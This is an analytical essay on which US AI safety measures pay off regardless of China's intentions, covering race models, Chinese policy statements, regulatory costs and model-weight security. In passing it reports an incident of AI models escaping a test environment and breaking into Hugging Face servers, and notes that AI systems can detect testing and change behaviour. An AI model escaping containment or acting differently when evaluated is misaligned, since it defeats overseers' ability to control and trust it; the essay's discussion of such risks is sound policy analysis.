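# US AI safety measures that pay off whatever China intends

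## What a no-regret measure is, and what is uncertain about China

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and each government treats the technology as a matter of national power. Many of the researchers who build these systems think the systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen or by escaping their operators' control. American debate about these dangers keeps returning to whether Chinese developers would also spend time and money on safety if American developers did, or would use the time to catch up.

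Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with confidence what China intends, and analysts who read the same documents disagree. A no-regret measure is one that leaves the United States better off than going without it under every plausible reading of China's intentions. The usual candidates are protection of AI laboratories against theft, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, defence of power grids and hospitals against AI-enabled hacking, government testing of new models, laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend). The case for controls on the export of advanced chips depends much more on a judgement about what China's leaders would do with the chips.

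### Where the term comes from

"No regrets" became a policy slogan in the climate debate of the late 1980s. Officials faced unsettled science and expensive remedies, but some remedies had benefits that did not depend on the science. Insulation, for example, cuts fuel bills whether or not the planet warms. James Baker, then the US Secretary of State, argued in early 1989 that governments should start with steps they could justify on grounds other than climate, and the phrase became associated with the George H. W. Bush administration. In the mid-1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defined a no-regrets measure as one whose benefits other than those to the climate, such as lower energy costs and less local pollution, at least equal its cost to society.

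Energy economists asked why, if insulation pays for itself, owners hadn't already installed it. Sceptics suspected that engineers had overlooked things like disruption and managers' time. Defenders pointed to landlords who choose the boiler while their tenants pay for the gas. The same question applies to any AI measure advertised as no-regret. Sometimes there is a decent answer. For example, a DNA supplier that screens its customers pays for the screening, while everybody gets the protection. Without such an answer, somebody has probably underestimated the measure's cost.

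### Terms that sound alike

In decision theory, one option *dominates* another when it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A no-regret measure dominates doing nothing in roughly this sense. It need not dominate other measures, so the same money might do more elsewhere.

*Robustness* is a looser standard than no-regret. Planners call a policy robust when its results are acceptable across a wide range of futures, even if it brings a modest loss in a few of them.

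In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret*, a rule for choosing among options. An option's regret in a given state of the world is the gap between its result and the best result any available option would have produced in that state. Savage's rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Despite its name, a no-regret measure can have a lot of regret in his sense, because another option may have produced a much better result. His rule can also pick an option that produces a net loss in some state.

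Depending on what China intends, a *low-regret* measure could turn out worse than doing nothing, but only slightly. One such measure is harmless, but a dozen might not be if each delays American developers by a few weeks.

### The test

Two readings of China frame most of the argument. On one, China is a sincere partner, a state whose leaders want AI risk reduced for its own sake. On the other it is an instrumental rival, whose leaders use safety talk to gain advantage while racing. Call a reading $r$. The net value of a measure to the United States under that reading is

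$V_r = B - C + D_r$

where $B$ is the benefit at home, $C$ is the cost, and $D_r$ is the part that depends on China. $B$ and $C$ are what an analyst would write down if no Chinese AI industry existed. $D_r$ has three ingredients. The measure may change the lead, meaning the time, usually counted in months, by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. It may leak knowledge to China, or stop a leak. And Chinese officials and companies may respond to it, by copying it or by exploiting it.

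A measure is no-regret if $V_r$ is not negative under any reading on the list. The surplus at home, $B - C$, must therefore be large enough to offset the worst value of $D_r$. A measure with almost no Chinese component passes whenever its surplus at home is positive. A measure with a large Chinese component needs either a large surplus at home or a Chinese component that is never very negative.

The test covers only uncertainty about China. Estimates of $B$ and $C$ can also be badly wrong, so a measure could pass and still waste money. A reading of China should count as plausible only if evidence supports it, because for any measure someone could invent a reading under which it backfires.

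### A worked illustration

The measures and all the numbers below are invented. The units are arbitrary.

- *Accident drill.* Laboratories and agencies rehearse a serious AI accident once a year. The surplus at home is 3. A sincere partner copies the drill and has fewer accidents of its own (+2). A rival learns a little from whatever the agencies publish (−1).
- *Fixed wait.* Every developer waits six months before releasing a new model. The surplus at home is 2. A sincere partner matches the wait (+5), and a rival spends the six months closing the gap (−6).
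- *Open toolkit.* The government pays for free software that makes AI models more dependable. The surplus at home is 2. A sincere partner uses it to make its models safer (+2), while a rival bent on building the most capable model gains little from tools its best laboratories could write themselves (−1).

| Invented measure | Surplus at home | Value if sincere partner | Value if instrumental rival | Largest regret over those two | Value if fast follower |
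|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident drill | +3 | +5 | +2 | 2 | +3 |
| Fixed wait | +2 | +7 | −4 | 6 | +2 |
| Open toolkit | +2 | +4 | +1 | 3 | −2 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

If only the two main readings of China are considered, the drill is worth more than twice as much with a sincere partner as with a rival. It is still a no-regret measure because its value is not below zero in either case. People who disagree completely about China can therefore agree to hold the drill while arguing about how much good it does. The toolkit is also no-regret, but the wait is not.

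Savage's rule also picks the drill here, since 2 is the smallest figure in the regret column, but it would not do so with every set of numbers. If the wait were worth 12 with a sincere partner and lost only 1 against a rival, its largest regret would be 3 and the drill's would be 7. The rule would then choose the wait, even though it leaves the United States worse off if China is a rival.

The last column adds a third reading, in which China is a fast follower. Its leaders care little about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or racing to the frontier, and want cheap, dependable products in every factory and office. The wait does no harm in this case, because a follower copies what American companies release, and a delay in release holds it up too. But the toolkit gives China what it needs to take markets from American firms, so the Chinese component drops to −4 and the toolkit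 fails. Adding a reading can remove measures from the list but never add any, which is a reason to be wary of a list based on only two readings.

A serious objection to the no-regret test is that it rejects measures with good expected payoffs. Someone who puts the chance that China is a sincere partner at $p$, and the chance that it is a rival at $1-p$, should expect the wait to beat doing nothing once $p$ passes 4/11 (about 36 percent), and to beat the drill once $p$ passes 75 percent. Someone that sure of China's sincerity has no reason to settle for the drill alone. The value of the test therefore depends on how confident the evidence allows anyone to be that China is sincere.

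### Evidence that the concern is sincere

In mid-November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published an article on what it called an "intelligence explosion", a phrase usually applied to AI that improves itself faster and faster. The Chinese term is a little softer, and some readers take it as "intelligence burst". According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article contained a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But some may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it contained no call to slow down.

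A warning in a journal for Party officials is still better evidence of sincere concern than a speech to foreigners, because a government that talked about safety only for show would have less reason to frighten its own officials.

Other Party outlets have published similar worries. In an interview in People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said it would be better to slow down slightly and make the foundations of safety firm. He also argued that the usual method of training models on human feedback would probably fail for superintelligent systems. Zeng was giving his own views, but the newspaper's editors chose to publish them. China Daily published the English version in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline.

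In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes it as more a network than an agency. It joins Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several research bodies close to the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts at the time, it showed few signs of taking on model testing, though some of its members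 ran their own tests.

Singer and colleagues thought the experts' concern about catastrophe appeared genuine, but that the government's backing probably came mainly from a wish for a say in international discussions. Both judgements can be right, so it is hard to attribute a single intention to "China".

### Evidence that safety talk is an instrument

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, uses Beijing's own documents to make the sceptical case. China's 2017 plan for AI put international standing first among the technology's benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. His best evidence is a more recent AI safety framework from China's internet regulator, which is full of phrases familiar from the international safety community. In commentary published with it, experts explained that the framework would help "gain international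 trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. Because this motive is stated in a domestic document, it deserves the same extra weight as the *Qiushi* article.

Colville adds that Chinese officials have kept promoting open-weight models, whose weights (learned numbers) anyone can download and modify, although the risks of misuse are well known. He and his colleagues also used an old, simple trick to get dangerous instructions from leading Chinese chatbots. The chatbot result is the weaker part of his argument, since poor safeguards might come from haste or inexperience as easily as from bad faith. He advises expecting "China first, not safety first".

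Chinese officials and state media have publicly rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, proposed a coordinated approach to the pace of work on the most capable models. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy group. In November the state tabloid Global Times was still mocking Americans for debating whether to slow down, in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*.

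But this is weak evidence that Chinese officials are indifferent to the risk. Donald Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI that same month, and few people conclude that every American official is indifferent. The Chinese government could fear loss of control and still suspect that a slowdown proposed by the leading American company would keep China in second place. A July commentary on the *Qiushi* website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"; Zhong, 2026), expresses both attitudes. It discusses an incident that month in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong treats loss of control as a real danger, blames it on lax American policy, and rejects any halt to development.

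Sceptics can also point to SCSP's finding that the public doctrine of the People's Liberation Army shows little sign of any group that favours restraint.

### Evidence for a fast follower

Much of what Chinese officials write fits neither main reading well. Channing Lee argues in the SCSP analysis that Americans debating AI weigh speed against safety, while the Chinese weigh it against control, chiefly the Party's control over information and social order. She cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who listed six categories of AI risk and began with political security, including faked recordings of senior leaders that could set off unrest. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke likewise concludes from Chen's essay that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

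Some evidence suggests that China favours speed, though the government's targets concern the use of AI. Its "AI+" programme aims for AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In *China's AI Strategy*, the translator introducing an essay by Di Dongsheng remarked that China's leaders so far seem to prefer practical adoption to America's pursuit of superintelligence. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post.

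Chinese companies complicate this picture somewhat. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (October 2025) noted that Alibaba's public embrace of superintelligence challenged the idea that China cares only about applications. Since then, jacquesthibs reports, the developer Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI a very plain idea. Leaders who favour adoption could still end up in a race that their companies started.

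Most of this evidence consists of public statements, which do little to distinguish the readings because a clever rival and a sincere partner would say many of the same things. Action that required a sacrifice would distinguish them better, for example if officials held back a profitable Chinese model because of a catastrophic risk. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no substantive domestic policy that had come out of CnAISDA's work. The internet regulator's latest framework does now recognise loss of control and AI-assisted biological attack as risks, and some companies have changed their practice, but this hardly justifies 75 percent confidence in any reading. Worried scientists, a status-conscious leadership and a security ministry afraid of unrest are probably all pushing for the same policy, and this mix of motives may be different in three years.

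### The official dialogue after Shenzhen

Talks between the governments could in principle reduce the uncertainty. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November. After their September meeting in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Neither side agreed to slow anything down. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters report that ran in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

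The leaders then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account pledged greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his statement alongside the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

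Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", but in his speech to the same summit he promised to block any "globalist" regulation of the technology, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, and the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. After Shenzhen, the United States had a channel for incidents, a promise to compare testing methods and a spoken understanding about weapons. None of these binds China to any safety practice, so an American measure that helps only if China reciprocates still depends on a guess about China's intentions.

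### "AI safety in parallel"

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) contains the closest published statement of the no-regret idea. Sheehan thinks binding agreements that are effectively enforced are probably out of reach for now. He instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps advancing the technology while reducing its risks, because its leaders judge this essential to their own security "regardless of what the other does". The most important decisions are made within each country, out of self-interest.

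Talks still have a limited role in his plan. They can spread methods of testing for dangerous abilities and let each side see whether the other has thought seriously about a risk. He hopes to build confidence in the other side's understanding, without asking anyone to trust its intentions. He also insists that safety must not be traded for concessions on other issues. If Chinese officials offer more safety only in return for looser chip controls, he would have the Americans walk away, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not produce real safety work.

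Sheehan's rule of thumb for what to share fits the Chinese component of the test. He suggests that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The 2 percent is leakage, which counts as a loss when a rival gains it. The 25 percent can count as a gain even when a rival gets it, because an escaped model or an engineered pathogen can cross borders. So $D_r$ need not be negative just because China's leaders are insincere. Whether it is positive depends on how much of the danger from a careless Chinese laboratory would reach Americans, which Sheehan does not estimate.

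He describes an approach for two governments and hopes both will adopt it, whereas the no-regret test applies to American measures one at a time, with no assumption about Chinese effort. He also says little about what a country trying to stay ahead gives up by doing safety work, which is where most American opponents of such measures start. He concedes that his approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. Any list of no-regret measures might also prove insufficient, because it leaves out everything that is worthwhile only when both countries do it, which may well include a mutual limit on the most dangerous kinds of development.

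## What a safety measure costs if China is racing

Every safety measure uses money, researchers, computing power or time that a developer could have used to make its models more capable. Suppose that China is racing, that the two countries are nearly level, and that whoever builds the most powerful system first will dominate the other. A one-week delay might then decide the race. On this argument no measure is strictly no-regret, because even one that has a net benefit at home may add some chance, however small, of an enormous loss from China winning the race.

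*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a formal version of the argument. It defines a country's security as

$U = m_{own} - \psi \, m_{rival}$

where $m$ is the capability of each country's AI systems and $\psi$, a positive number, is the strength of the rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of $m$, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure for as long as its opponent keeps going. Both countries reason this way, and both end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. But the formula has no term for an accident. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. Anyone who thinks a serious accident could come as soon as a Chinese victory should reject the formula.

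### How a race wears down safety

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does include accidents. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Luck and resources determine each team's capability $c$, and each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

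A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own.

They solved the model for three states of knowledge. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$, and there are $n$ teams. A team that cuts its safety by a sliver $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than watching a rival win. Against that, it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

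$s = \dfrac{\mu}{en}$

or at complete safety if that fraction exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both push safety down. A larger $\mu$ pushes it up, because wide differences in skill leave less to gain from cutting corners.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the second-best matters. The second team can win by dropping its safety just below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's safety level. That gives it a payoff of about $s - \Delta$, compared with $(1 - e)s$ if it lets the leader win. It therefore stays out as long as $s$ is no higher than $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, which rises with the size of its lead.

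In the remaining case each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and weaker teams take more risk because they have less to lose. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
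| Two teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team has a fair chance of winning without cutting corners, and cutting them would put that chance at risk. Once two teams learn that they are close, each can see that a small cut in safety would win it the race. More competitors usually mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.

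These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, and each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by a full unit. Many real precautions slow a team down far less.

### When luck also matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this structure but let the weaker side sometimes win. In their model of two states, a state whose performance is ahead by $d$ wins with probability

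$w = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-md}}$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ measures how decisive the race is. The outcome is close to a coin toss when $m$ is near zero, and the slightest lead guarantees victory when $m$ is very large, as in the earlier model.

Under this formula, the objection that any loss of performance from a safety measure might be fatal holds only if the race is both close and highly decisive. Suppose a precaution lowers a state's performance by 0.01. If the two states are level and $m$ is 20, the state's chance of winning falls by about 5 percentage points. If $m$ is 1 and the states are level, the drop is a quarter of a point. If $m$ is 20 but the state already leads by 0.3, the drop is about a twentieth of a point.

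Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since each side has more to gain by cutting corners. They also corrected the earlier result about knowledge. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drop their precautions if they are close. In the paper's main numerical example, open knowledge is more dangerous only when $m$ is above about 6.

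They support the model with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up the contest. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, the United States had 40. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it, but this one shows that a government can take risks to catch up with a rival that is actually behind.

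### How large the lead is

American AI developers appear to be ahead of Chinese ones. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global problems, China's best models now score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

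According to the same account, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Researchers estimate that this difference alone should leave China about 13 months behind. China's actual lag is shorter, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes much of the discrepancy to distillation, training one model on another's outputs. This slightly weakens the case against delay. If Chinese developers make up half the gap by copying American models, delaying the release of those models also delays the copies, so the US lead shrinks by less than the length of the delay.

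All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Developers use their best systems internally before releasing them, so the gap between the best unreleased systems may be larger or smaller. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, still listed how to measure the American lead as an open question.

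### What the rules cost

The best-known attempt to estimate how much safety rules would reduce this lead is Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The main proposals at the time were bills that would require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they found.

He started with two non-profits that already ran such tests, METR and Apollo Research, and guessed their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would be at most 0.1 percent of that. People he knew at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 percent, ten times higher. He allowed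 perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of rules, which he expected to include outside audits and checks on the location of chips.

Alexander then put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold. If training costs rise by 2 percent, the same money buys a model 9.8 times the size of China's best instead of 10 times. He also estimated that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so extra costs can be converted into time. The 80,000 Hours figures of 16-fold and 13 months work out to about 11 months for each factor of ten, just below his range.

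| Rise in training costs | Tenfold advantage becomes | Time lost at one to two years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the tests alone) | 9.99-fold | 4 to 8 hours |
| 2% (his estimate) | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5-fold | 4 to 7 months |

Even a hawk might accept the loss of a few days out of six months. But the second line of the table is a guess. It comes from a commentator who favours the rules whose cost he was estimating, and the step from 0.1 percent to 1 percent relies on unnamed laboratory staff. It also applies only to the largest developers. A smaller company that spent the same $25 million on tests for a $500 million training run would add 5 percent to its costs.

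The treatment of delay is a bigger weakness, because a developer can't recover lost time by spending more on chips. A rule that made a developer hold a finished model for thirty days might add almost nothing to the training bill, yet it would shorten the lead by about as much as a 10 percent rise in costs. However, if the company can keep using the model in its own research while customers wait, it loses revenue but little technical ground, whereas a rule that halts training for a month sets it back the full month.

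Money is also a poor measure of the people and chips that safety work uses when both are scarce. Amazon, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses, does not expect to have enough computing power to meet customer demand this year or next. When chips are this scarce, a test that uses a thousand of them displaces other work, whatever they cost.

Small costs also add up, as Alexander acknowledged. He supposed that he had underestimated the cost tenfold and that there were ten such rules, which would double the cost of training and, according to the table, take four to seven months off the lead. He answered that other decisions, above all on chip exports, change the balance far more. That is a good argument about priorities, but anyone who proposes a list of cheap measures should still estimate the cost of the whole list.

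He makes a better point about where the burden falls. He divides the contest into computing power, models, and the applications that schools, factories and armies build on them, and thinks China is most likely to win on applications. A few rules for the largest developers barely affect applications. He contrasts such rules with a Colorado law that required any institution using AI for important decisions to carry out yearly assessments and hear appeals. If China is mainly a fast follower that wants useful products everywhere, a burden on every school and hospital would probably hurt the US more than one on a few giant companies.

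### Slowing down alone

The downside of a slowdown by American developers depends more clearly on China than that of any other measure. If American developers stopped for three months, they would keep their lead of six and a half months if Chinese developers also stopped, but could lose nearly half of it if Chinese developers continued at full speed.

Amodei accepted this limit in "We Must Pace the Frontier", the September 2026 essay that Chinese state media attacked. He wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have". If US companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible, to give developers room to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to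 get safety right.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied to Amodei in the newsletter ChinaTalk. On a trip to Washington, she had heard several people say that stricter export controls would widen the US lead and make them more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thought the policies implied "the larger, the better". Chinese models had repeatedly trailed in evaluations while Americans kept describing China as catching up.

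She thinks people lump the gap between American and Chinese models together with China's other strengths, then treat the combination as a reason not to regulate. She argues that most of these strengths would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. Fears that Chinese researchers are going home are based on a few famous cases. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. That figure leaves out graduates who never went abroad, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of China's best are now staying in China. But her main argument doesn't depend on the figure. If nobody ever considers the American lead large enough, the United States will never use it to slow down.

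The race models help explain why nobody could give her a number. In the version where everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader can choose complete safety once its lead, $\Delta$, is at least $e$, which represents how bad a Chinese victory would be. Tests of AI models cannot measure $e$. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster needs twice the lead of someone who thinks it would be half as bad. People who say the lead is too small to slow down should be able to say how bad they think a Chinese victory would be, and roughly what lead would change their minds.

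A larger lead is not always safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races that Robert Trager also worked on, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the findings, a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race, and their position in it affected how often they chose unsafe development. A high risk to themselves did not stop them from choosing it. Their measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict their choices once the researchers controlled for position and the history of play. Experiment participants are very different from Chinese leaders, but the result suggests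 that a desperate follower may be more dangerous than a comfortable one.

Secrecy makes voluntary pacing harder still. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a model in which rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before the others respond, which makes breaking the agreed pace more tempting. The model concerns firms, but a Chinese laboratory that kept its best system private would face the same temptation.

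### Other ways to regret a cheap measure

A measure that takes almost no time can still leave the country worse off, for example by giving false reassurance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have led people to assume that deterrence will always work. They also note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. An official who sees a clean test result might then approve something he would otherwise have stopped. In that case the benefit at home, $B$, is negative and the measure fails whatever China does.

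The no-regret test also leaves out what else the same people could have done. Few engineers can secure a data centre or design a good test, so a weak programme that employs them takes them away from other work even if its budget is tiny.

Opponents worry most about what the first step will lead to, and Alexander took this seriously because activists usually start with small requests and move on to larger ones. He still expected the next requests to be modest. Within about a year, though, Amodei, the head of a leading developer, proposed slowing frontier AI development, a much larger step than audits. There is no evidence that the earlier bills led to his proposal, but the proposal does count against Alexander's forecast.

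Alexander also thought that small rules might prevent large ones. Governments overreact after disasters, and he suggested that a minor AI catastrophe could do to the industry what the attacks of 11 September 2001 did to aviation. If a 1 percent cost halved the chance of such an event, he thought it would probably be worth it even for someone who cared only about speed. It is hard to know in advance whether the first measure will lead to more regulation or less. That probably depends on how the law is written, and a measure that only a new vote can expand is easier to accept than one that an agency can tighten on its own.

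### An accident at home also loses the race

The objection that opened this section assumes that winning the race brings an enormous prize. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption for the sake of argument and use it to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed superpower, then a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would threaten them just as gravely. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would have time to respond. In theory, such fast growth is also when losing control is most likely.

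In the terms of the race models, suppose the United States regards a Chinese victory and a disaster as equally bad, so that only a safe American win counts. The probability of that outcome is $w \times s$, where $w$ is the chance that the United States wins and $s$ is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. A precaution that lowers $w$ and raises $s$ is worthwhile if $s$ rises by a larger proportion than $w$ falls. If $w$ is 80 percent and $s$ is 85 percent, a measure that lowers $w$ by one percentage point has to raise $s$ by about 1.1 points. If a disaster would be worse than a Chinese victory, as most people who fear extinction believe, a smaller increase in $s$ would be enough.

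*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the largest such measure, a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, a country either races or pauses, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country does best to pause, even while its rival races, if it fears loss of control enough and is far enough ahead. When the two are nearly level, both race unless that fear is very great. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

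This reply applies only to measures that make an accident less likely. A reporting form that nobody reads takes a few hours and does not raise $s$. American precautions also do not directly reduce the risk of an accident in a Chinese laboratory, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness matters more.

A long slowdown without China would also use up the lead that gives the US room for caution. If the US waited six months while China kept working and copied little, a lead of six and a half months would almost disappear. The two countries would then be nearly level, and in these models that is when both have the most reason to drop their precautions. A measure that delays the US by three to six days would leave the lead almost unchanged.

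## Protecting model weights and laboratory secrets

A developer that spends a few extra days on precautions loses a few days of its lead, but theft of its best model can erase the whole lead overnight. People who think the United States is racing China therefore have a strong reason to want American laboratories secured. So do people who worry mainly about accidents, because no developer can control or recall a stolen model.

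### What a thief gains and what he still lacks

A frontier model's weights take a huge amount of computing, data and research to produce, but they are just a set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words it reads and writes. Training costs have grown enormously since then, so stealing the weights would now save a thief even more.

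Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

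A thief who steals a model's weights does not get the training code, the data or the researchers who remember which experiments failed, so he can use the model but cannot build its successor. His copy gets no updates and is out of date once the developer releases its next model. He also needs chips to run it. A criminal with one job in mind can rent enough, but a country that wants the model in every factory, or many thousands of copies doing research, needs a great many, and China is short of them. A good team could still learn from the copy by studying it and by training other models on its answers.

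Some secrets are much smaller than model weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they take up terabytes and are hard to move unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture (the design of the network). In early December 2026, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that an adversary who stole such findings or reached them independently could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western information, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. A joint statement from the NSA and other officials added that the danger was not immediate or widespread. A mathematical method might fill only a few pages, so limits on copying large files would not protect it. Background checks and rules about who may know what would help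 more.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

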